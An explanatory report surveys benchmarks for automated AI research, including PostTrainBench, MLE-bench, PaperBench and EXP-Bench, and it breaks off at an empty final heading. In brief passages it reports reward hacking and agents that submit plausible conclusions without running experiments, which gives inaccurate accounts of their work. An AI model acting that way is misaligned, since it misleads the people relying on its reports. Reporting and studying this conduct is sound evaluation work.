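# How automated AI research has been evaluated: scored tasks, peer-reviewed AI papers, and what each can show

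## What an evaluation of automated AI research has to measure

Automated AI research uses AI systems to do the work of the people who develop them. That work includes finding a question worth asking, planning and programming experiments, and interpreting the results. AI systems already write much of the code, and evaluations test how much of the remaining work they can do. In most evaluations, researchers either set a task that a program can score or have a system write a scientific paper, which they send to human reviewers.

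Whether AI systems can do AI research matters because forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that they can. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the feedback loop behind those forecasts: AI systems that are good at AI research in effect enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better systems, which enlarge it again. They estimate that if such systems reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands of people. AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected gradual progress, from tools that speed up programming, to systems that handle sub-tasks under human direction, to systems that carry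 out complete research cycles alone. A test result is useful to a forecaster if it helps show how far current systems have progressed through these stages.

The systems under test are usually agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool such as a code editor, terminal or web browser, takes in the result, and continues until it stops or its budget runs out. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, memory, instructions and loop. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, points out that a test of an agent evaluates the model and scaffold together, so either may be the cause of a bad result.

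### One project from start to finish

Published papers are a poor guide to how research happens because they present the idea that worked and leave out most of the steps that led to it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) traces those steps for eight machine learning projects, using the researchers' own accounts of why they took each one. One of the eight projects is small enough to describe in full.

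The project began around 2019, when researchers asked how a program could learn to turn a table of facts into sentences from only a few hundred examples. They read earlier work and chose an existing design, the pointer-generator network, which can either copy a value from the table or produce a word of its own. It was a natural choice because most of the output consists of values from the table. They programmed the network and trained it on sets of 50 to 500 examples. It copied the values reasonably well, but the words it put between them were ungrammatical.

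After a mediocre score, the researchers examined what had gone wrong instead of just adjusting settings. They concluded that the task takes two separate skills, copying and writing fluent language, and that only copying is easy to learn from a few examples. They searched the literature again for a source of fluent language and found the pre-trained language models that had just come out, such as GPT-2. No new paper helped them join such a model to the copying mechanism, but when they reread the pointer-generator paper, they saw that its design is essentially a switch between a language model and a copier, so they could replace the language model and keep the rest. They built the hybrid, ran the experiments again and published the result.

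Li and Chen remark that a system that received only a score for the first result might well have come up with "use GPT-2", but it would have had no record of why the copier should stay.

A research project can be divided into stages in different ways. The one above has about seven: choosing a question, reading prior work, forming a hypothesis, designing and coding experiments, reading the results, changing course, and writing up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses four, from coming up with ideas to analysing results. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists more than sixty tasks in six categories, including some that a small academic project hardly has, such as keeping a large computing cluster working.

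For testing, the distinction *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) draws between implementation and research taste is more useful than any of these lists. Implementation is writing code, debugging it and running experiments. Research taste, which this report calls research judgement, is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments, interpreting results and abandoning what fails. In the table-to-text project, the researchers used implementation to produce both the failed pilot and the final model, and judgement to get from one to the other.

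Judgement can also mean rejecting a result that scores well. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model to reason by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. A verifier, a program that scores output without human judgement, checked the answers. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the team designed a longer training process. The first intermediate version from that process scored 59.0% on the same competition, and a search that kept only changes that raised the score would have discarded it. The finished model reached 79.8%. During the longer process, the team also added a reward for keeping to one language. The reward slightly lowered performance, but the team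 judged the loss acceptable because people preferred the more readable output.

### The four parts of an evaluation

An evaluation of an agent consists of a task, the resources the agent is allowed, a grader and an inference from the grade. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides evaluations into more parts, but these four are enough to compare the tests in this report.

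The task defines what the agent must do and what counts as success. In a verifiable task, a program can score success, usually as one number. In open-ended research, the researcher must also decide what to test, what would count as an answer and when to change course. Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. That is sound advice for testing software agents, but it excludes much research, where competent people disagree about whether a result is worth having.

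Resources are the time, computing power, money and tools that the agent may use. They matter most when someone compares the agent with people. A human baseline is the result people achieve on the same task under stated limits. Without one, it is hard to know whether a score is impressive. Jaffe and Sherburn allowed each attempt at their tasks up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and up to 120 hours of elapsed time. They recruited 24 human experts, had at least two attempt each task under the same limits, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. They caution that a different budget or group of experts could change how the models compare.

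The number of attempts is also a resource, and it is easy to overlook. Agents' results vary from run to run, so a score depends on how many attempts the agent gets and how many must succeed. An agent that succeeds in 75% of independent attempts would score about 98% if the evaluation counts the best of three attempts, but about 42% if it tests reliability by requiring all three to succeed.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the two main families of evaluation differ in their grader, which turns the agent's output into a verdict. One family uses a verifier, which costs little and gives the same verdict every time but can handle only tasks whose success the designers could specify in advance. The other uses blind peer review, in which researchers assess a paper without knowing who, or what, wrote it. Reviewers can weigh an open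 question, an odd choice of data or a conclusion that goes beyond its evidence, but each verdict costs much more. Some evaluations instead use an AI judge, a language model that grades the work, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria). Anthropic advises calibrating such judges against human experts.

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that inferring capability from benchmark results depends on assumptions about what being capable means, though people often present the results as direct measurements. A thermometer reading also depends on theory, but physicists have settled that theory, and nobody has settled one for research ability.

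### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they wanted to measure things like personality that, unlike height, can't be measured directly. They called such a quantity a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its users say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language model benchmarks. Validity can fail at any of four steps: a benchmark's designers start from a phenomenon, choose a task to represent it, choose a metric to score the task, and then make a claim about the phenomenon.

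Suppose an agent receives a program that trains a small language model, with instructions to lower the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text it is learning from. The agent lowers the loss by 5% overnight. Suppose also that the gain is real and that other people can reproduce it.

The agent has then shown that it can do only one part of the project described above, which is to devise changes to a program, code them, run the experiments and keep what helps. The evaluators chose the question and decided what would count as an answer, and the program they supplied drew on years of other people's reading and ideas. The agent never had to ask whether a lower training loss was worth pursuing, though a model can achieve one by memorising its training text without becoming more useful. It also didn't have to work out from a failed pilot that the whole approach needed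 replacing, or defend a conclusion in writing. The result is good evidence that the agent can lower the training loss of a small model overnight, but it supports the broader claim that the agent can do AI research for only one stage out of about seven.

Specialists would call this a gap in content validity, the degree to which a test covers all the important aspects of its construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) also describes two statistical checks that go back to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl in 1955. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a benchmark for research ability ranked models in the same order as an ordinary programming benchmark, its designers would have reason to suspect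 that it too measured programming.

Evidence of this sort is often missing. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covers benchmarks of every kind up to 2024, so these figures describe the field as a whole rather than tests of research in particular.

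### From a good score to faster progress

People who cite a benchmark result in an argument about the future of AI usually make two inferences, each of which needs its own support. They infer that an agent that scored well can do AI research, and then that AI progress will speed up as a result.

A score must be sound before it can be taken as evidence of ability. An agent can raise its score in a way the designers did not intend, without doing the task better, which is called reward hacking. The answer may also have been in the model's training data or available to it on the web, which is called contamination. The next question is how much of the job the score covers, and a list of research tasks helps answer it. Epoch AI argues that forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure, and that such a list would let them see which parts of the job a rising score covers.

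An AI system's ability to do research may not lead to faster progress, and more benchmark scores will not show whether it does. Chan, Winter and colleagues name four frictions that could limit the speedup. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need computing power and data, which may not grow as fast as the supply of automated researchers. Some tasks may be hard to automate. Some processes are slow whether people or AI systems run them; training a leading model can take three months or more.

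Tasks that resist automation could limit how much agents speed up research as a whole. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. If agents do half of a project a hundred times faster, the whole project goes only about twice as fast. With the same speedup on nine-tenths of the work, it goes about nine times as fast.

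Amdahl's law assumes that every task stays equally necessary, which is probably too strict, since researchers with unlimited programming help might need fewer clever ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a more general ceiling on research capacity when automated labour is unlimited: L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)). Here L is human labour, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ, between 0 and 1, is how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the ceiling is ten times what the humans could do alone when σ is 0 (no substitution) and a hundred times when σ is 0.5. The effect of agents with the same abilities would therefore depend heavily on σ, which no test of an agent measures.

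Evidence about this step has to come from elsewhere, such as the history of AI progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite estimates of the returns to research effort. A value above 1 means that fully automated research would keep accelerating if nothing else got in the way. The central estimates for three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9, with substantial uncertainty. These estimates favour the forecasters, but only if agents can already do all of the research.

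A bad result should be interpreted as carefully as a good one, because an agent that fails at open-ended research might still speed up AI progress a great deal if much of that progress comes from improving numbers that a program can check.

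## Benchmarks that score an agent against a fixed metric

Most tests of automated AI research use a verifier. The designers give an agent starting material, a metric to improve, and a limit on time and computing power. The verifier then scores the result, usually on test data the agent has not seen.

### One run from start to finish

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which can only continue a text, into a useful assistant. The agent gets one of four small base models, one of seven target tests (in areas such as competition mathematics, programming or medical advice), one H100 chip, internet access and ten hours, but no starter code or training data. It tries to raise the model's score on the target test by any method except training on the test's questions or submitting a different model. An AI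 judge checks for violations of these two rules, and any run it flags receives the untrained model's score.

In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. The base model failed all 20 exercises the agent first tried it on. Opus 4.5 searched the web for suitable data, wrote a training program and added a filter to remove training examples that matched the test. It then began training on about 203,000 examples, but hit a time limit after nearly six hours, with the training 38% complete. With four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a training run. It fixed an error caused by a missing configuration file and found that the model now solved 28.7% of the exercises. A last round of training on 30,000 examples raised that to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62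 in model fees.

Opus 4.5 could check its model against HumanEval as often as it liked, so it could have kept whichever version did best on that test by chance. Many designers prevent this by splitting the data into a validation set, which the agent uses to compare its ideas, and a test set, which only the verifier uses. *FML-bench* (2026) describes 18 tasks built this way, with runs of up to 100 validation experiments. To see why the split matters, suppose an agent tries 100 changes that make no real difference, and chance moves each measured score with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 100 will look about two and a half points better than the starting program, but the apparent gain will disappear on fresh data.

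### Putting different tasks on one scale

Each task has its own metric, and averaging an accuracy with a training loss would be meaningless. The usual remedy is a normalised score, which measures how far the agent got from the starting point towards a reference solution, often one that people wrote:

normalised score = (agent's result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

Suppose the starting program labels 60% of images correctly, the reference solution 80% and the agent's program 75%. The agent gained 15 percentage points and the reference gained 20, so the agent's score is 15/20, or 0.75. A score of 0 means no improvement, 1 means the agent matched the reference, and a negative score means the agent's program did worse than the starting program. The formula also works when lower is better. If the starting loss is 4.0, the reference 3.0 and the agent's 3.5, the score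 is (−0.5)/(−1.0), or 0.5.

A normalised score on PostTrainBench depends heavily on two fixed points: the base models' weighted average of 7.5% on the seven tests, and the 51.1% average of the official versions that their developers post-trained. The best agent that Rank and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%, which gives it a normalised score of (23.2 − 7.5)/(51.1 − 7.5), or 0.36. Because of how the tests are weighted, this equals the plain average of its normalised scores on the seven tests. Those scores were very uneven, with 0.89 on writing correct calls to software functions but 0.12 on competition mathematics.

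A base model often scores badly because it gives answers in the wrong format. When Rank and colleagues showed the base models a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, the average rose to 18.1%. Measured from that baseline, Opus 4.6 covered only 0.15 of the distance to the official models. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, it got a normalised score of 0.61 for raising the base models' score from 8.5% to 25.5%, which is about what random guessing would get.

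The reference score needs the same scrutiny. One agent trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But Google's engineers were building a general assistant, while the agent was optimising for one test. Rank and colleagues see this as evidence that agents can beat human engineering on narrow targets, but caution that it doesn't show agents could produce a general assistant.

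The units of a metric can also change how much an agent appears to have improved on the starting program. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that uses perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a language model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 1 is perfect prediction. In one task, the starting program shrinks a model, leaving it with a perplexity of 53.4, and an agent's version lowered that to 16.2. Measured in perplexity, the agent covered 71% of the distance to perfect prediction. But the loss that researchers normally train on is the logarithm of perplexity, which fell from 3.98 to 2.79, and on that scale the agent covered 30%. Chi and colleagues use the logarithm so that this task is comparable with others that measure loss.

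### Comparing agents with people

RE-Bench, from 2024, was an early attempt to compare agents directly with human experts. Kirgis and colleagues describe it as seven research-engineering problems to be attempted under time limits. Its published agent scores are out of date because they come from 2024 models, but forecasters still use the human results. Rank and colleagues recount that Kwa and colleagues (2025) combined RE-Bench with other tasks calibrated on people and found a trend implying that, within five years, AI systems would automate software tasks that take a person a month.

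*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) avoided the expense of recruiting experts by using existing results from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset and are ranked against each other. The team, at OpenAI, started from 5,673 finished competitions, screened 586 by hand and kept 75. They estimated that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of these in under two hours, excluding model training time, and that 15 would take more than ten hours.

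An agent receives the competition's description and data and has 24 hours to submit its predictions. It can check that its file is valid, but it gets no score. Kaggle often keeps its test data private, and in those cases the team made a new test set, usually by holding back 10% of the public training data. The verifier determines which medal the agent's result would have won against the human entrants. Bronze goes to the top 40% in competitions with fewer than 250 teams, to the top 100 in those with 250 to 999, and to the top 10% in larger ones. The main score is the share of attempts that win any medal. Only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions, so a perfect score would be extraordinary for a person.

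In October 2024 the best system, OpenAI's o1-preview model in a scaffold called AIDE, won a medal in 16.9% of attempts. It averaged about seven gold medals per pass through the 75 competitions, and Kaggle's Grandmaster title requires five. Chan and colleagues warn against taking this comparison literally because some competitions never awarded medals, the test sets differ from the originals, and the agents could use methods invented after the older competitions closed. Later systems with more advanced scaffolds reached medal level in up to 47% of the competitions, according to Rank and colleagues.

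### Longer time limits and repeated attempts

The people who entered those Kaggle competitions often had weeks or months, while the agents had 24 hours. With AIDE, OpenAI's GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions in 24 hours, and extending the limit to 100 hours raised that only to 11.8%. It earned many of its medals in the first couple of hours and added others slowly. Rank and colleagues also found early progress on PostTrainBench, where agents reached about 10–12% after one hour. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, but OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to the ten-hour limit.

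If agents improve quickly and then level off while people start slowly and keep improving, an agent could beat an expert at two hours and lose to the same expert at thirty. Comparing agents with people therefore requires results at several time limits. Bespoke Labs, which built a 29-task benchmark called AutoResearchExam, points out that an agent that starts behind another agent may also overtake it by making better use of feedback. The benchmark's verifier shows the agent a validation score, but it also scores how quickly the agent's result on a separate hidden test improves over 24 hours.

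Agents also often fail to use the time they have. On PostTrainBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped after two or three of their ten hours. Rank and colleagues tried 20-hour runs but gave up on them because agents often stopped well before the tenth hour. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 joined the benchmark's public leaderboard with two entries, one in which it worked alone and one in which a person prompted it to continue each time it stopped early. The second entry measures what the model can do when someone else decides the work isn't finished. That may be the right measure for a company that can automate the prompting, but it is weaker evidence that the model can manage a project.

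A scaffold can also prompt a model to keep working. In the MLE-bench experiments, GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE, which repeatedly prompted it to improve its solution until time ran out. With two general-purpose scaffolds, which sometimes ended a run within minutes, it won medals in 4.4% and 0.8%. Persistence probably explains only part of the gap, because AIDE was also built specifically for Kaggle competitions.

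Repeated attempts improved results more than extra time did. With eight attempts at each competition, o1-preview won at least one medal in 34.1% of competitions, about double its score with one attempt. GPT-4o scored 17.0% with six attempts, about the same as o1-preview with one.

Chan and colleagues estimate such figures from a larger number of runs. If an agent wins a medal in c of n runs at a competition, the chance that a random selection of k runs contains at least one medal is

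1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. An agent that wins a medal in one run out of 16 has a 6% chance with one attempt and a 50% chance with eight. The headline figure averages this over all the competitions.

If o1-preview had had the same 16.9% chance of success in every competition, eight independent attempts would have raised its success rate to about 77%. It reached less than half of that, so it must have succeeded fairly reliably in some competitions and almost never in many others, where more attempts don't help much.

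Comparing a best-of-eight score with a person's has another problem. The agent succeeds if any of its eight attempts earns a medal, so the hidden test is in effect used to select the best attempt. A company that ran eight agents on a new research problem would have to choose among their results without knowing the answer.

### Variations on the task

Other benchmarks keep the same basic design but change what the agent starts with or what it has to improve. MLAgentBench, which came before MLE-bench, has 13 tasks. As Chan and colleagues describe it, the agent receives a simple working solution to each task, and the verifier counts how often the agent improves on it by at least 10%. MLE-bench made this harder by requiring agents to start from scratch. MLGym, another set of 13 tasks, includes games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Breakout as well as prediction problems. *ML-AutoResearch*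 (2026) reports that MLGym also scores the series of solutions an agent submits.

A Kaggle competitor can do well by applying known methods carefully. *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) was designed to require new methods, so its seven tasks come from competitions that conferences and research groups run on open research questions. The best agent, which used an experimental Google Gemini model, closed only 9.3% of the gap between the starting solution and the benchmark's target. That model dates from December 2024, so the result is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

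The 20 tasks in *AIRS-Bench* (2026) come from machine learning papers with state-of-the-art results, in areas from language modelling to forecasting, and the agent gets no starting code. MLS-Bench instead starts the agent with an existing machine learning system in each of its 140 tasks. The agent improves one component and can edit little else, and the verifier compares the result with expert human solutions. This restriction makes it easier to tell that a better method caused a better score. But Chi and colleagues object that it also reveals where to look for the improvement, which a researcher would have to work out, and that the score still doesn't separate better methods from better execution.

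### Results from the second half of 2026

Chi and colleagues designed AI4AI-Bench, published in August 2026, to test whether agents can improve training algorithms. They argue that this matters more for self-improving AI than other engineering work, because every later training run can benefit from a better algorithm. Each of the ten tasks starts from a real research codebase. The agent has four hours on one B300, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100, and can test its ideas on a substitute for the final metric that takes less compute. It submits only its code. The evaluators then run that code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model with a program the agent never had access to. They do the same with the original code, so any difference in score comes from the agent's changes or from chance.

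On their scale, the original algorithm scores 0.1 and the best possible result scores 1.0. The shrunken model mentioned earlier covered 30% of the distance between the two, so it scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30, or 0.37. Six systems, run at various settings, averaged 0.166. Claude Opus 5 came first with 0.250, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 0.191. Of 290 attempts, 124 did worse than the original algorithm or produced no usable model.

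These scores look worse than they are because the best possible result is usually a theoretical limit that no human researcher could reach either. A perplexity of 1, for example, would require a model to predict every word of real text with certainty. Chi and colleagues had no people attempt the tasks, so nobody knows what a good human score would be.

Each configuration attempted each task only once, so one lucky or unlucky run can also change an agent's average a lot. Opus 5 averaged 0.288 at the medium reasoning setting and 0.190 at the second-highest. Most of the difference came from one task, training a model to solve puzzles that take several moves, where Opus 5 scored 1.000 at medium and 0.144 at the second-highest setting. The original code for that task used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success after trial and error. The agents with perfect scores generated many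 puzzles, labelled each step with the best move and trained the model to imitate those moves.

Chi and colleagues also had a language model classify what the agents changed. Of 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 adjusted only how the training ran, such as how long it lasted or how large its steps were. These scored 0.126 on average, while the 122 that changed how the model learned averaged 0.226. Agents set to reason more changed the learning method more often, with the share rising from 8% at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest. Their average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Stronger models were also more likely to change the learning method, so the difference of 0.1 between the two groups of submissions doesn't show that any agent could gain that much by doing so.

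Agents did much better on *FrontierCS 2* (2026), which compares their code with code written by humans. Researchers took 48 computer science papers with published code, deleted the part that implemented each paper's main contribution, and had agents write a replacement. To pass, an agent has to beat the deleted code on a hidden test. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that, with a five-hour limit and no internet access, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 tasks and two versions of Google's Gemini 4 passed 26 each. Every agent failed the same 16 tasks. The papers cover databases, security and robotics as well as machine learning, so the benchmark tests computer science research in general. It doesn't test the most valuable decision, which is where in the system a new idea would help, because the original researchers had already made it.

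FrontierML, which the startup Synthetic Sciences presented in November 2026, gives the agent more to decide. It has 25 open machine learning problems, including how to train a language model without backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), agents have 12 hours with H100 chips and must devise their own measures of progress because they can't see the final evaluation criteria. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best average, a normalised 0.523, and none of the five models reached the high-performance level on any problem. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) describes a benchmark of the same name but credits it to another company, Induction Labs. On that benchmark, larger computing and data budgets raised the scores of some models, including Opus 5.5.

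The lowest recent score comes from Mini-Frontier-Lab, which Meta's research group FAIR and four universities released in December 2026. It divides the work of a language model developer into 29 tasks, from training a model from scratch to running the finished assistant for users. Faisal (2026) reports in *Meta Hands AI Agents the Keys to an AI Lab* that Fable 5.2 was again the best agent, but reached the level set by human experts in only 3.4% of its attempts. This is compatible with its headline score of 0.523 on another new benchmark of AI research, because that score is an average that gives credit for partial progress, while the 3.4% counts only attempts that reach the expert level.

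### Advantages of a fixed metric

Kirgis and colleagues argue for a different kind of test, but they grant that automatic verification makes evaluations "objective, repeatable, and cheap to scale". People can agree that an agent's idea lowered the perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2 even if they disagree about whether the idea is interesting. They may still dispute whether the agent achieved this legitimately, and reward hacking is a serious problem for these benchmarks.

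Because the tasks stay the same, evaluators can measure progress from one model to the next. On PostTrainBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%. Opus 4.5, released that November, scored 17.1%, and Opus 4.6 reached 23.2% early in 2026. Evaluators can also change one part of a system and hold the rest fixed. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold but 7.7% in an open-source one, barely above the untrained models. An evaluator who used only the open-source scaffold would have badly underestimated the model.

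Repeated runs also show which differences are too small to trust. The top four agents on PostTrainBench scored between 20.2% and 23.2%, with standard deviations of about 1 to 2.5 points across three runs, so their scores are too close to rank firmly. Scores on single tests varied far more. Opus 4.6, for example, averaged 75.9% on function calling with a standard deviation of 17.8 points.

These benchmarks cost less than paying experts to read and judge research, but they are not cheap. One pass through MLE-bench takes 1,800 hours of computing on a single chip, and the 16 passes behind o1-preview's score would take 28,800. A full PostTrainBench run costs up to about $840 for chips, plus model fees of under $35 to about $910. A university group can afford that and can test a new model without finding new graders.

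Comparison with people is the hardest of these advantages to obtain. Kaggle's rankings are free to reuse, but the people in them worked with older tools and different deadlines. A published program such as those in FrontierCS 2 shows what its authors achieved, but not how long they took or what they could have done with another five hours. To compare people and agents under the same limits, evaluators have to recruit and pay experts, and may need to do so again when they change the tasks or the time allowed.

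## Repeating published papers, and scoring by rubric and AI judge

Evaluators can also ask an agent to repeat published research, which requires it to complete a whole project rather than improve a single score. The paper defines the task, and its results show what a correct answer looks like. Some of these benchmarks give the agent the finished code, while others give it only the text of the paper. An agent that starts with less has more ways to be partly right, and several of these benchmarks use an AI judge to assign partial credit.

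### Rerunning the original code

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) sets the easiest of these tasks, which is to reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. People often fail even at this. In a 2022 reproducibility challenge, only 18 of 28 machine learning papers with code and data were completely reproducible. Old code may need an unrecorded version of a software library, or may not run on newer hardware.

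CORE-Bench uses 90 papers from computer science, social science and medicine, each at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the agent receives the output of a successful run and only has to find the right numbers in it. At the middle level, it gets a file that sets up the software. At the hardest level, it has to install everything itself, work out which command to run, and then answer questions such as what accuracy a neural network reached after a certain amount of training. The team ran each paper's code three times and accepts any answer within the range predicted from those runs. To pass a task, the agent must answer every question about the paper correctly. In September 2024, the best agent passed 21% of the hardest tasks.

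### Rebuilding the experiments from the text

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent one of 20 papers that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, chose for special presentation in 2024, along with some clarifications from the paper's authors. The agent must write all the code for the experiments and may not look at the authors' code. When it finishes, the evaluators copy its work to a fresh machine and run it from the start, so they can tell results that the code produces from numbers the agent typed in.

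Most attempts at such a task partly succeed, so the team wrote a rubric for each paper with one of its authors, which took several weeks per paper. Each rubric is a tree that starts with the replication of the whole paper, branches into the paper's main contributions and then into smaller outcomes, and ends in "leaves" that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves. For each leaf, the judge checks whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether the result matches the paper's, and gives a score of 1 or 0. Each item above the leaves gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

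A very small rubric for the table-to-text project might look like this, with invented weights and results:

| Branch and its weight | Requirement | Type | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid model (3) | The code joins a language model to the copier | Code | 2 | 1 |
| Hybrid model (3) | The hybrid trains on 50 to 500 examples | Execution | 1 | 1 |
| Hybrid model (3) | The hybrid beats the older network | Result | 2 | 0 |
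| Older network (1) | The code implements the older network | Code | 1 | 1 |
| Older network (1) | The older network trains on the same examples | Execution | 1 | 0 |

The hybrid branch scores (2 + 1)/5, or 0.6, and the older network scores 1/2, or 0.5. The total is (3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.5)/4, or 57.5%. The agent gets more than half marks without reproducing the paper's one finding. Starace and colleagues give partial credit deliberately, so that small improvements raise the score, but an agent that scores 20% has not necessarily replicated a fifth of the results.

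In the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 21.0% and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. A different scaffold, which prevented agents from stopping early, raised o1 to 24.4% but lowered Claude to 16.1%. In a cheaper version of the benchmark, where the judge grades only the code and nobody runs it, o1 scored 43.4%, so it was much better at writing code that looked right than at getting results from it. The agents' programs ran for an average of five and a half minutes, though the evaluators allowed 12 hours.

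For a human baseline, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. They made three attempts to replicate each of four papers, and after a week only the best attempt at each continued. On the three papers that people worked on for 48 hours, the best attempts averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1. o1 led at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. The comparison somewhat favors the people, because it uses their best attempts but o1's average. They could also use ChatGPT and other AI assistants, so this is a baseline for experts with the tools of early 2025.

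### Checking PaperBench's judge

An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt at a PaperBench task, so a language model does it. To check the model's accuracy, the team graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared the verdicts on each requirement. A judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini agreed with the human grades on 83% of requirements, compared with 48% for random guessing. Its F1 score, which takes into account both wrongly passed and wrongly failed requirements, was also 0.83. It cost about $66 per paper, while the larger o1 scored 0.84 and cost $830.

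When an agent fails most of a rubric's leaves, the judge's mistakes don't cancel out, even if there are hundreds of leaves and the error rate is only 17%. Suppose the judge is wrong about 17% of the requirements the agent met and 17% of those it didn't. An agent that met 20% of the requirements would score 0.20 × 0.83 + 0.80 × 0.17, or about 30%, and one that met 40% would score about 43%. Both scores are too high, and the gap between them has shrunk from 20 points to 13. The judge would still rank the two agents correctly, but estimating how much of a paper an agent can replicate requires knowing both error rates.

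### Carrying out an experiment, and extending one

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is meant to test experimental procedure, which a replication score mixes with much programming. It has 461 tasks drawn from 51 papers. In each, the agent gets a research question, a rough description of the method, and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. It has 40 minutes to design the experiment, complete the code, run it and draw a conclusion. An AI judge compares the design, code and conclusion with the paper's, and the evaluators run the code separately. The judge also checks the agent's logs for signs that it opened the paper or made up data.

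The agents earned partial credit fairly often, and their better scores for design, code and conclusions were about 20% to 35%. The highest-ranked agent, o3-mini in the OpenHands scaffold, scored 18% for design, 20% for code and 21% for conclusions. But it got all three right, with code that ran, in only about two of the 420 tasks checked in full (0.5%).

Much of that gap arises because a strict score requires every part to be right. An agent with an independent one-in-five chance of getting each of four parts right would get all four right 0.16% of the time. If its chance on each part rose to four in five, it would get all four right 41% of the time. A strict score can therefore stay near zero for years while agents improve, then rise very quickly. Partial scores can overstate what agents can do, because a sensible guess at the conclusion can earn credit. Kon and colleagues found that agents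 using OpenHands often submitted plausible answers without running the experiment.

These figures are out of date, because the models date from early 2025 or before. The version of the benchmark that Kon, Ding and colleagues (2026) published at ICLR, another leading conference, has the same headline results.

*RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can implement new experiments that extend 12 published papers. Experts wrote the instructions, and the agent works in each paper's original code. A verifier runs the result and checks whether it meets the success criteria, so no AI judge is needed. Because the experiments are new, contamination is less likely. In the version published in July 2026, the best of 12 agents succeeded on about 33% of the tasks. Extra hints from people raised the best result, but it stayed below 44%, so unclear instructions were probably not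 the main obstacle. The agents didn't have to think of the extensions themselves, whereas ResearchGym, a later benchmark, gives them a research question and hides the human answer.

### What CORE-Bench shows after saturation

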